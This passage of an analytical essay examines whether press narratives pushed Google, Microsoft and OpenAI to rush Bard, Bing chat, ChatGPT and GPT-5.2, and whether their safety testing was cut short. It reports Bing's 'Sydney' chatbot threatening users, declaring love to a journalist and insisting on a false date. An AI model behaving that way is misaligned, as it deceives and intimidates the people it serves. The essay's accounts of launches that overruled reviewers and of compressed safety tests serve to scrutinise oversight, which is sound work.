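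In both accounts, the reviewers identified risks, Gennai changed the analysis before sending it to senior leaders, and Google released Bard anyway. Her statement doesn't make clear whether those leaders saw the reviewers' conclusion that Bard wasn't ready or only a longer list of risks. The written evaluation would show which, but Google hasn't published it.

The former employee who spoke to Fox Business, after a separate controversy over Google's image generator in February 2024, gave a harsher version. This person alleged that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses, and that managers had refused to let employees who were worried by early results examine the data behind Bard. The source summed up the refusal as "We got to get to market because we are losing to ChatGPT". Gennai defended her decision by saying that Bard was a preview product and that demonstrations did not typically go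 through the review steps. Google called these "old claims that reflect a single former employee’s view". The source could be one of Bloomberg's 18, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. The source attributed the hurry to a competing product and did not mention the press.

There is much better evidence that Google tested Bard and ignored the results than that it tested Bard less, and the difference matters for the claim about testing. Staff who tried the chatbot and reviewers who assessed it found serious faults, and leaders still released it. The refusal to examine the data is a specific example of Google skipping a proposed check, but the account comes from one anonymous source. Employees also told Bloomberg that the pace left too little time to study possible harms. Others at the company thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

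It's also hard to establish how much testing Google normally did before a launch. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with some exceptions for sensitive subjects and Google's cloud business. Without a record of the tests Google originally planned, we can't show that it cut any short. Gennai's remarks in December are better evidence, because she was discussing lower pass marks only weeks after ChatGPT appeared. A lower pass mark can be as dangerous as a shorter test, since both can let the same faults reach users.

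### When would Google have released a chatbot otherwise?

At a conference in October 2025, Pichai said that "in a different world", without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. He said that Google's model still had problems to fix and that the company faced a greater reputational risk than OpenAI did. In a 2026 podcast, he repeated that Google had built a similar chatbot first and held it back. He said that its answers could still be dangerous or inconsistent and that it needed more training based on human feedback (Free Press Journal, *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai*, 2026).

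Pichai's "few months" is ambiguous. If he was counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a few months later is about when Bard came out, so Google hardly hurried. If he was counting from Bard's actual release, ChatGPT brought the launch forward by a few months. Pichai also has an obvious interest in making Google's decision to launch after ChatGPT look considered, since a chief executive would rather have held a product back for safety than have missed an opportunity.

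Pichai's account is more believable where it agrees with his critics. He said that ChatGPT's launch excited him because "I knew the window had shifted". Bloomberg's sources similarly said that Google's leaders had come to think the public would forgive a flawed product if the company called it an experiment. Both accounts suggest that ChatGPT made releasing a flawed chatbot seem safer for Google, as well as more urgent. Friendly coverage of ChatGPT may have helped create that impression, but it could have encouraged Google to release Bard even if nobody had described Google as behind.

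Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, called the idea that OpenAI had forced Google to act "just a media narrative" in an April 2023 interview with Futurism. He said Google had been working on a product like Bard, and on making it safe, since at least mid-2021. He also said Google had nearly released something in the fall of 2022 but dropped it, partly because of concerns he had raised.

Lemoine had tested LaMDA for bias, so he knew about the earlier safety work. But Google fired him in the summer of 2022, after he publicly claimed the model was sentient, so he wasn't there for the code red or the March review. His account is also hard to reconcile with an interview that Zoubin Ghahramani, Google's vice president of research, gave about four weeks before ChatGPT came out. O'Brien reported that when asked whether Google should let people mass-produce AI content without controls, Ghahramani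 said, "The answer to that is no, not at this stage." Google might still have been planning a more tightly controlled release. But less than five months after the interview, it opened Bard to the public over its reviewers' objections.

Lemoine's account makes it likely that Google would have released some chatbot in 2023 anyway. The 100-day deadline, the memo about a response to ChatGPT and the change in approval standards make it likely that Bard came out sooner than that chatbot would have, probably by weeks or months. Nobody has produced an earlier schedule to measure the difference against. The evidence that Google moved up the announcement is stronger, because Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft's announcement even though Google already had an event planned for that Wednesday. In both cases, the evidence suggests that Google was responding to OpenAI and Microsoft. None of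 the executives or employees quoted in these accounts said that an article had changed a date.

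## Why did Microsoft release Bing chat when it did?

Microsoft was challenging Google's lead in search. Its search engine, Bing, had for years been "Google's also-ran competitor", as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* put it. But few reporters in early 2023 described Microsoft as behind in AI, because it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had early access to that company's models. When Microsoft opened Bing chat to a limited group on February 7, most of the first coverage was flattering. Three days later, Mollman wrote in Fortune that Microsoft was "stealing the limelight". By the end of the month, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* suggested that the product "may have earned too much praise too early on".

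This makes Bing chat a useful comparison. If Microsoft rushed too, companies can rush even when no one says they are behind, and in other cases something other than coverage may explain why companies rushed after being described as behind. The praise came after the launch, so it can't have made Microsoft launch earlier, but Microsoft could have expected it. Reporters had spent December and January asking whether Google was in trouble, and a rival search engine with a working chatbot was sure to get their attention.

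### Microsoft's reasons to hurry

Microsoft's executives had worried about falling behind in AI for years. In 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that competitors' progress had made him "very, very worried", and Confino (2024) credits the exchange with starting the company's AI investment. In December 2022 Nadella pointed out that OpenAI's 250 people were outdoing Microsoft's 1,500 and asked, "Why do we have Microsoft Research at all?", as reportedly described by The Information (cited in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*). Both men were comparing research teams, which they could do without relying on press coverage.

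The clearest sign of a publicity motive comes from a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing when OpenAI gave it only a few weeks' notice that ChatGPT was about to open to the public. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some Microsoft employees feared ChatGPT would take attention away from the new Bing. Since work on the new Bing began before ChatGPT came out, neither ChatGPT nor the articles about it can have started the project.

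Still, the employees were complaining about OpenAI's launch date, and the Journal didn't report that Microsoft moved its own date in response. Some people at Microsoft saw an advantage in launching second, because the Bing team could learn from how the public used ChatGPT.

Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, argued for speed more bluntly in an email, writing that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about "things that can be fixed later". In his view, the first company to introduce a product in a new market wins in the long run "just because they got started first", and "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". The New York Times published these lines in April 2023, and Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* reprinted them.

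The Times wrote that Schillace had sent the email "last month", meaning March, weeks after Bing chat came out, so the email can't have influenced the launch. The view he expressed may already have been common at Microsoft in February, or the launch may have encouraged it. Schillace was also writing about winning a market, which a company would want to do even if journalists didn't rank it.

For a company with a small share of the search market, though, attention and customers are hard to separate. Engadget reported that Bing's traffic rose 15% early on and that people downloaded its mobile app 750,000 times in the first week. Many of them presumably heard about it from the news. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push* speculates that Microsoft rushed the chatbot out to get more people to use its ad-supported search engine. If so, press coverage was valuable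 to Microsoft mainly as free advertising.

Bing chat ran on a version of GPT-4, and Microsoft released it on February 7, about five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name. Google opened Bard to the public a week after OpenAI's release. If Microsoft had waited for OpenAI, its lead over Google would have shrunk from roughly six weeks to one. But no schedule from before ChatGPT has become public, so we don't know whether February 7 was earlier than Microsoft had planned.

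### OpenAI's advice to slow down

According to the Journal, OpenAI suggested early in 2023 that Microsoft take more time. Its team warned that the unreleased version of GPT-4 needed more training and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take a while, but Microsoft went ahead. When TheWrap asked about the report, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company "doesn't comment on rumors or speculation".

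If the account is accurate, it's strong evidence that Microsoft rushed the release, because OpenAI, which developed the model, had described the fault before users ran into it. But the Journal's sources were anonymous, and they spoke after events had made the warning look wise. OpenAI also had something to gain from a slower Bing, since ChatGPT was competing with it for users and the two companies' sales teams sometimes pitched to the same customers. Even if OpenAI was acting in its own interest, its warning matched what went wrong quite closely.

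It isn't clear what "more training" meant. Soon after the launch, the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had licensed a model that lacked the human-feedback training OpenAI had used to make ChatGPT better behaved, and had rushed it out to beat Google. This matched some of Willison's suspicions in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*. The Journal's report is consistent with Branwen's guess but doesn't confirm it.

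Microsoft's own staff had also raised warnings. About ten months before Bard's release (around May 2022), ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking, according to the Times. A few more weeks of testing would have done little to settle those worries, but more training might have fixed the problem that concerned OpenAI.

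Google released Bard over the objections of its own reviewers, and Microsoft seems to have released Bing chat over the objections of its partner. These two launches suggest that the chance to take the lead can make a company disregard warnings about as readily as the fear of losing it. Two launches are very little evidence, and the comparison is complicated by Scott's fear, since 2019, that Microsoft was falling behind. But Microsoft's behavior is hard to explain by press coverage, because so little of it described Microsoft's AI as behind.

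### The complaint from India

On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Its replies had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, its answer included the line "You are irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they closely resembled what people saw in February 2023. Another user wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered asked whether the post was about Bing (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*).

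After these posts resurfaced, a Microsoft spokesperson said Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, built on earlier models, that the company began testing in India in late 2020. Public tests inside Bing followed in a few countries in 2021, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023). This history makes it less likely that Microsoft hastily built a chatbot after seeing ChatGPT, though tests of an older model provide little evidence of how a new one will behave.

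Gary Marcus, an AI expert and author, wrote that he had at first thought the Indian exchange was a hoax. He reasoned that if it was real, Microsoft had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave, had "powered through" anyway and had forced Google to drop its caution. But a forum post doesn't show that anyone in charge of the launch knew about the problem, and Google had begun to hurry in December, before Bing chat was out.

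Microsoft's statement also left out the 2022 test of GPT-4 on Indian users without the Deployment Safety Board's clearance. Madhyamam Online reported that OpenAI had advised against that test. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety, described the same incident to the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

Campbell testified that the model did not present a huge risk in itself. She objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes people could rely on, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had called her. They would have preferred a frightening story, so her view that the risk was small is easier to believe. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios,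 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But Musk was arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so we can't infer from the verdict whether Campbell was right about India.

A copy of the Wikipedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)* dates the start of the GPT-4 test only to "sometime in the winter of 2022", which could be just before or just after ChatGPT's release. If Gupta was already talking to GPT-4 on November 23, then Microsoft skipped a safety review before the press had much of a chatbot race to cover. His complaint would also have been a direct warning about the model Microsoft launched in February, whereas a complaint about an older model would have been a weaker warning.

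### "Impossible to discover in the lab"

People outside India soon had similar experiences. Within a week of the launch, Fortune (2023) reported that users said the system was sending "unhinged" messages. In examples given by The Conversation, the chatbot threatened to kill a professor at the Australian National University and tried to convince a user that it was still 2022. On February 16 The New York Times published a long exchange between its technology columnist Kevin Roose and the chatbot, and later put the story on its front page. The chatbot called itself Sydney, told Roose it loved him and said he was not happily married.

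Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft likewise argued in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, that it had to develop the product in the open. It had found that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person provoking it. It added that most users would never see this, and that 71% of the ratings on AI-powered answers were positive.

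This defense is partly right, because a testing team can hold only so many conversations and can easily miss a fault that appears late in an unusual chat. But the Indian complaint weakens it. Gupta found the fault in the kind of public trial that Microsoft considered necessary, and nobody acted on the result. A longer trial would have helped only if someone had read the complaints. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases.

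Scott's claim also looks too strong if taken literally. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the company's safety work, describes a program that poses as a user in conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then checks those conversations for harmful content. Engineers could presumably have let the conversations run past 15 questions and made the simulated user hostile. They had reason to try this, because users had goaded Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, Tay, into posting racist messages within a day of its release. The account dates from April, though, and Microsoft may not have finished all of these tools by Bing's launch. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did write that the company had built measurement systems before the release.

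Microsoft did test Bing chat before releasing it. It began studying GPT-4 in late summer 2022, red-teamed the model with OpenAI and then ran many more rounds of tests on the finished product. According to a longer excerpt of Parakhin's tweet, copied by a commenter on Marcus's newsletter, the team concentrated on accuracy, security and "RAI issues", meaning responsible AI. The measures Microsoft later described cover harmful content, ungrounded answers and attempts to get around the safeguards, none of which clearly includes an unwanted declaration of love. The public record therefore suggests that Microsoft spent months testing for the wrong faults and then launched earlier than OpenAI thought it should. It doesn't show that Microsoft cut any planned test short.

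### Repairs after the headlines

Press coverage more plausibly changed what Microsoft did after the launch than when it launched. In its post about the first week, Microsoft said it "may need to add a tool" for restarting a chat. The Times published Roose's conversation shortly afterwards. On February 17, in the next post of its *The new Bing & Edge* series, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, effective immediately. The session limit was a third of the length at which Microsoft had said problems arose. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked the limits to "a flurry of incidents" involving researchers and journalists, while Microsoft attributed them to user feedback.

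Both explanations could be true, because the journalists were also users. Roose's Times article embarrassed Microsoft publicly, but it also gave the company a detailed record of a fault. By then Microsoft had other reports and its own data, and it had acknowledged the problem with long chats before the article appeared. The coverage probably made the response faster and blunter. Gupta's complaint had been on a forum for nearly three months without any visible effect, while the new limit came one day after Roose's article. Part of that difference must be due to the much larger number of people using Bing in February.

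These stories described a faulty product, and none of them called Microsoft slow. The company responded by restricting the chatbot, and users then complained about the restriction on social media. Within days Microsoft raised the limit to six exchanges per session and 60 per day and promised to bring back longer chats as it improved the model, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By March 25 it allowed 20 per session and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). The session limit was then higher than the 15 questions at which the trouble had started.

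## Has OpenAI moved releases forward when called behind?

OpenAI has hurried a release, or said it would, at least three times, and the press described its competitive position differently each time. When it released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no reputation for being behind. In January 2025, a cheap Chinese model had just raised doubts about its lead. By December 2025, journalists were writing that Google had overtaken it. If being described as behind makes OpenAI release early, it should have hurried least in 2022 and most in December 2025.

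### ChatGPT in two weeks

In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks, and they released it thirteen days later, according to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times. Three people with knowledge of the company told the Times that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 and a few chatbots in early 2023. Its leaders changed their minds partly because some of them worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4. They also thought that releasing a chatbot built on an older model would get them feedback for improving the new one.

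In June 2026 Reuters identified the rival as Anthropic. Its article, which Inside Retail republished, said that Altman heard rumors in mid-November that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. One person recalled the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks". The rumors were accurate, as Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and was keeping it from the public while it did safety research.

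According to the same report, OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. ChatGPT came out 91 to 121 days earlier than that. A date that officials "considered" is weaker evidence than a scheduled one, and some of the same people may have spoken to both news organizations. But the two accounts, published more than three years apart, agree on the sudden order, the two-week deadline and the earlier plan to wait for GPT-4. They also fit with the few weeks' notice OpenAI gave Microsoft.

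Forbes gave a different explanation in February 2023, which Willison (2025) quotes. It said OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in fall 2022 to work on more specialized tools, then returned to it in November because those tools hadn't caught on inside the company and products like Stable Diffusion were making AI popular. The two explanations could both be right, since the tools' poor reception would explain why OpenAI chose a chatbot, and the rumors about Anthropic would explain the deadline.

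None of these accounts mentions an article that described OpenAI as behind. Altman was reacting to a product the public had never seen. The fear of being upstaged was partly about publicity, so OpenAI's leaders may have been thinking of the headlines Anthropic would get if it went first. Google may have had a similar concern when it announced Bard a day before Microsoft's event. If so, expected coverage was a motive, and it could have arisen without any published story.

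OpenAI's directors can't have pressed for the release, because the company didn't tell them about it. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in a May 2024 podcast interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media* reported that she said the same in a video deposition, which the jury saw in 2026 during Musk's lawsuit. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, wrote that Toner found out from screenshots and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being "very informed about things". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication".

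Neither witness was neutral. Toner had helped to fire Altman in 2023, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. But Toner had given this account two years before the trial. Her account shows that the board did not check the release, but it's only weak evidence of haste, because executives may not have thought the release important enough to mention. Some employees expected a chatbot built on a two-year-old model to bore people.

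### "We will pull up some releases"

About a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its app was the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. On the night of January 27, Altman posted that R1 was impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price". He said having a new competitor was invigorating and added, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.

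Altman's post is the clearest public statement by an OpenAI executive that the company would move release dates because of a rival. He gave DeepSeek's product and price as the reason. He also posted after days of publicity about DeepSeek, and BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* treated the post as a reply to it.

Altman didn't say which releases he meant. BGR guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had unveiled but not yet released. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini by the end of January and GPT-4.5 in February, but didn't release o3 until April. *OpenAI Is in Trouble* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, described a new and very cheap OpenAI model, presumably o3-mini, as the company's response to DeepSeek.

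o3-mini is poor evidence that OpenAI brought anything forward. On January 17, three days before DeepSeek released R1, Altman said OpenAI planned to release o3-mini in about "a couple of weeks", and it came out on that schedule. GPT-4.5 or o3 may have come out sooner than OpenAI had intended, but we would need their earlier target dates to know. Altman's post after R1, promising to move up some releases, was useful to OpenAI whether or not any date changed, because it gave customers and investors reason to expect something better soon. Coverage of a rival may lead to promises like this more readily than to early releases.

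Altman later said that DeepSeek had also set off a code red. He guessed that OpenAI would declare one "once, maybe twice a year, for a long time" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*). OpenAI has also declared one over Anthropic's Claude, according to *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). The December 2025 code red was to last eight weeks, which OpenAI said was longer than usual because of the holidays. Two code reds of that length would cover almost a third of a year. OpenAI releases new models every few months, so some launches would fall during a code red by chance.

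### What OpenAI knew before the headlines

Altman seems to have been worried about Google's next model before the public could use it. In November 2025 The Information reported on a memo in which he warned staff that Google's progress could "create temporary economic headwinds" and that the "vibes" would be rough for a while. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI braces for rough vibes* dates the memo to October, while Goldman dates it to the last week of November. October is plausible, because Sun's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* (2025) reports that Altman also talked that month about a model code-named Shallotpeat that was meant to challenge Gemini 3.

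OpenAI's executives were already pushing for faster growth. In October they declared a "code orange", a lower-level alert, after Google's image generator, Nano Banana, briefly helped the Gemini app rank above ChatGPT in the app store. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an article that Low (2025) republished as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, and Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, according to SlashGear's *Is OpenAI Falling Behind In The Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Race'?*. Wong reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a podcast that the company had internal models as good as Gemini 3 and would release them soon. The podcast was probably Core Memory's *OpenAI's Research Chief On The Soup Wars, Poker And The Next Models*, an interview recorded a couple of days after Gemini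 3 came out. If so, OpenAI was already planning an early response, though "soon" is vague.

Coverage in the two weeks after Gemini 3 was fairly mixed. An article excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s lead under pressure as rivals start to close the gap* said the company's lead was under more pressure than at any time since ChatGPT's launch, so it still treated OpenAI as ahead. The Rundown AI described Google as taking the lead, but its story was about Altman's own memo. Some of the coverage Altman could have read in November about OpenAI falling behind was therefore a report of what he had told his staff.

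Altman sent the code red memo on Monday, December 1, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed it with its own sources. Goldman reported that Altman also told staff in the memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that the model had beaten Gemini 3 in internal evaluations.

On Friday of that week, The Verge's *OpenAI 'code red' response to Google* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 was ready. Its sources said that OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December but had moved the date forward to December 9 because of pressure from competitors. OpenAI didn't comment before the article appeared. It released the model on December 11.

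If the reasoning model in Altman's memo was GPT-5.2, as seems likely, OpenAI had already chosen the week of December 8 for the launch when he declared the code red on December 1. In that case, articles published later could not have influenced that choice. They include some of the harshest coverage, such as an article SlashGear dates to December 9, in which Wong wrote that OpenAI had "never appeared to be this far behind across so many dimensions". Any article that did influence the choice most likely came out in the 13 days between Gemini 3's release and the memo.

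### How many days did OpenAI gain?

GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 and 10 days after the code red memo. To work out how far OpenAI moved the release forward, we need the original date, which The Verge's sources gave only as "later in December". OpenAI moved it forward by 9 to 20 days if it had planned to launch between December 20 and December 31, but by only four days if it had planned for December 15. Companies tend to avoid launching business products between Christmas and New Year, so a shift of about a week and a half seems more likely than one near 20 days.

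OpenAI also might not have launched on the planned date if it hadn't moved the release forward. The Verge noted that OpenAI's dates often shift because of development problems, a shortage of servers or rivals' announcements, and this launch slipped by two days even after OpenAI had moved it forward. A late-December launch might have slipped into January, which would mean the model came out more than 20 days early. OpenAI also holds models back, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

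The launch was probably less rushed than the short gap since the previous model suggests. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on August 7 and GPT-5.1 on November 12, according to 9to5Mac, so it waited 97 days before the first update and 29 before the second. But even a launch on December 31 would have come only 49 days after GPT-5.1, so OpenAI had apparently planned a quick update before it changed the date.

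Even 20 days is much less than the three or four months by which OpenAI seems to have brought ChatGPT forward, when no one was calling the company behind. We would expect the opposite if being called behind were the main reason for early releases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a company of about 375 people releasing an experimental chatbot can change its plans more easily than one with 3,200 employees and 800 million weekly users. But the ChatGPT release does show that a rumor about one competitor can be enough to make OpenAI hurry.

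OpenAI may have moved another product forward in the same month. Altman had said, according to the Journal, that a model with better images would follow in January, and OpenAI released a new image generator on December 16. But the January model was also supposed to be faster and have a better personality, so it may have been a separate product.

### Simo's denial

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, told reporters at the launch that the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but that "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said the company had been building the model for many months. OpenAI executives added that selected customers, including the legal start-up Harvey and the software companies Notion and Box, had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn pointed out that this meant the model was complete before Altman declared the code red.

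Simo's denial and The Verge's report can both be true. The Verge's sources attributed the change of date to competitors, and Simo denied that the code red was the reason. Competition could have led OpenAI to change the date in late November, before Altman declared the code red.

Simo also said that GPT-5.2 should not be seen as a direct response to Gemini 3, which is harder to reconcile with The Verge's account. Her statement is reasonable if she meant that OpenAI hadn't built the model in three weeks, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI chose that launch date. Rogelberg took Simo to mean that the extra resources from the code red had sped up the launch. On that reading, her denial is compatible with some effect on timing.

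Each account also suited OpenAI. At a bad time for the company, The Verge's sources told the public that a model was ready and should close the gap with Google. Simo had reason to make the launch look unhurried, because a new lawsuit that day alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide.

### Did OpenAI cut any testing?

On launch day, TechCrunch wrote that some employees had "reportedly" asked for more time (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* is a copy of its article). The earliest account of this request is in the Journal article that Low republished on December 9. According to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay the release so the company could "make it better". The Journal didn't say how many employees asked or how long a delay they wanted.

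It also didn't say that they were worried about safety. Employees who want to make a model better may want to fix a dangerous fault or just improve its writing. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing quality, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. More time might have helped, but Altman blamed a decision to put the company's limited resources into coding and reasoning.

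Most of the evidence is about when OpenAI launched a model that it had apparently finished. Launching a finished model two weeks early may only remove two weeks of waiting. Customers had used the model for several weeks, but they were checking how well it worked for them, so their use doesn't show that testing was adequate. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that "the safety protocols have been followed", but its framework sets no minimum number of days for those protocols.

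One report gives reason to doubt that the model was finished. According to Sun's summary, The Information reported on December 2 that an OpenAI model code-named Garlic still needed more training on specialized data, as well as testing and safety evaluations. Chen had told colleagues that OpenAI wanted to release a version of it as soon as possible, perhaps as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, by early 2026. Kahn later wrote that Garlic was GPT-5.2's code name, and the day before the launch Altman posted a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic.

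If GPT-5.2 was Garlic and The Information's description was up to date, OpenAI did the remaining training and safety evaluations in nine days at most. That would be a good reason to suspect that it rushed the testing. But customers had used the model for weeks, which is hard to reconcile with that timeline unless they had an earlier checkpoint. The Information may also have been describing a larger version, or relying on a source whose knowledge was a few weeks old. The dates of OpenAI's safety evaluations would settle the question.

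### Gemini 3 or the articles about it?

The Verge's sources and Simo disagreed about how much competition mattered, but neither mentioned the press. OpenAI could try Gemini 3 on the day it came out and see its own position on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, which it followed closely. Altman wrote in the code red memo that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Journalists used the same leaderboard to show that OpenAI had fallen behind, so Altman's alarm and the coverage had a common source.

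OpenAI also had figures on its users. Kahn and colleagues cite preliminary estimates that visits to ChatGPT's website fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November, while visits to Gemini's rose by 14.3%. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, alluded to a slowdown in ChatGPT's growth on a call with investors in November, according to Sun.

On the day GPT-5.2 came out, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had "less of an impact on our metrics than we feared", according to The Standard. OpenAI had therefore brought the launch forward before it knew how much Gemini 3 would hurt it. Articles about Google's success could have added to that fear, but Altman had apparently been expecting trouble since October. A late-November message proposing the new date and giving a reason would be much better evidence than either the leak or the denial.

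Altman reportedly thinks of a competitive threat as a pandemic, which a company has to fight before it spreads. According to Kahn and colleagues, he has said, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." An executive who believes this would move a launch forward as soon as a rival's model looked good, even if journalists hadn't yet said his company was behind. But a successful launch also brings a rival press attention, so Altman may have wanted to limit Google's good coverage as well as its sales.

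## Has safety testing become shorter, and why?

The dates of OpenAI's safety tests on GPT-5.2 aren't public, so we can't tell whether the company shortened the tests when it moved the launch forward. We have rough testing times for some other models, and these fell from about six months for GPT-4 in 2023 to a few days for some testers of o3 in 2025. Much of the detail comes from a Financial Times investigation published on April 11, 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3.

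### What eight people told the Financial Times

The newspaper article *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) cites eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, and that testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. Some testers of o3 had less than a week.

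Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relayed an account from one person who knew about the GPT-4 tests, who said that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months in. This is the most worrying detail in the investigation, because a week-long test would have missed them. But in 2022 testers were still learning how to examine a model like GPT-4, and an experienced team with better tools might now find the same dangers in days. To judge how much a short test misses, we would need to know what the dangers were and why they took so long to find.

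The investigation also found that OpenAI had not kept up one of its more demanding tests. The company had committed to fine-tuning its models, which means training them a little further on specialized data, to see how dangerous they could become if someone misused them, for example to develop biological weapons. This requires custom datasets and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The company's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o on one biological task and none for newer models. Anyone can check this in the published report, so it is better evidence than an anonymous complaint about haste.

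OpenAI replied that no common standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. Its new Preparedness Framework, published four days after the investigation, says testers might fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because outsiders could then modify them. For other models, it calls for tests on a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request. OpenAI may therefore have decided that the expensive test was unnecessary for models it keeps on its own servers. That view is defensible, but the framework's commitment is narrower than the one the Financial Times described.

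Another complaint was that testers examined checkpoints instead of finished models. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released, which outsiders can't verify without access to both.

A current tester told the newspaper, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", a remark repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automation had allowed it to shorten testing. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the investigation, a spokesperson pointed to the new framework. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether testing got worse, but they seem to agree that it took less time.

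### Testing times by model

GPT-4o, from May 2024, fits the same trend. The Washington Post reported that summer that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week. According to Windows Central, OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party before the safety team ran its tests, and a source said, "We basically failed at the process." Companies have to plan events in advance and can cancel them, but the early invitations are still a sign that OpenAI had settled on a date before it had test results. It announced GPT-4o a day before Google's developer conference, so with even a short delay it would have lost the chance to go first.

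Comparable figures for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. The closest we can get is a 27-day interval between dates that OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 the company determined that Astra might have reached OpenAI's "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then ran more evaluations, confirmed the finding publicly on September 1 and released the model on September 3.

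| Model | Reported time | Who reported it | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
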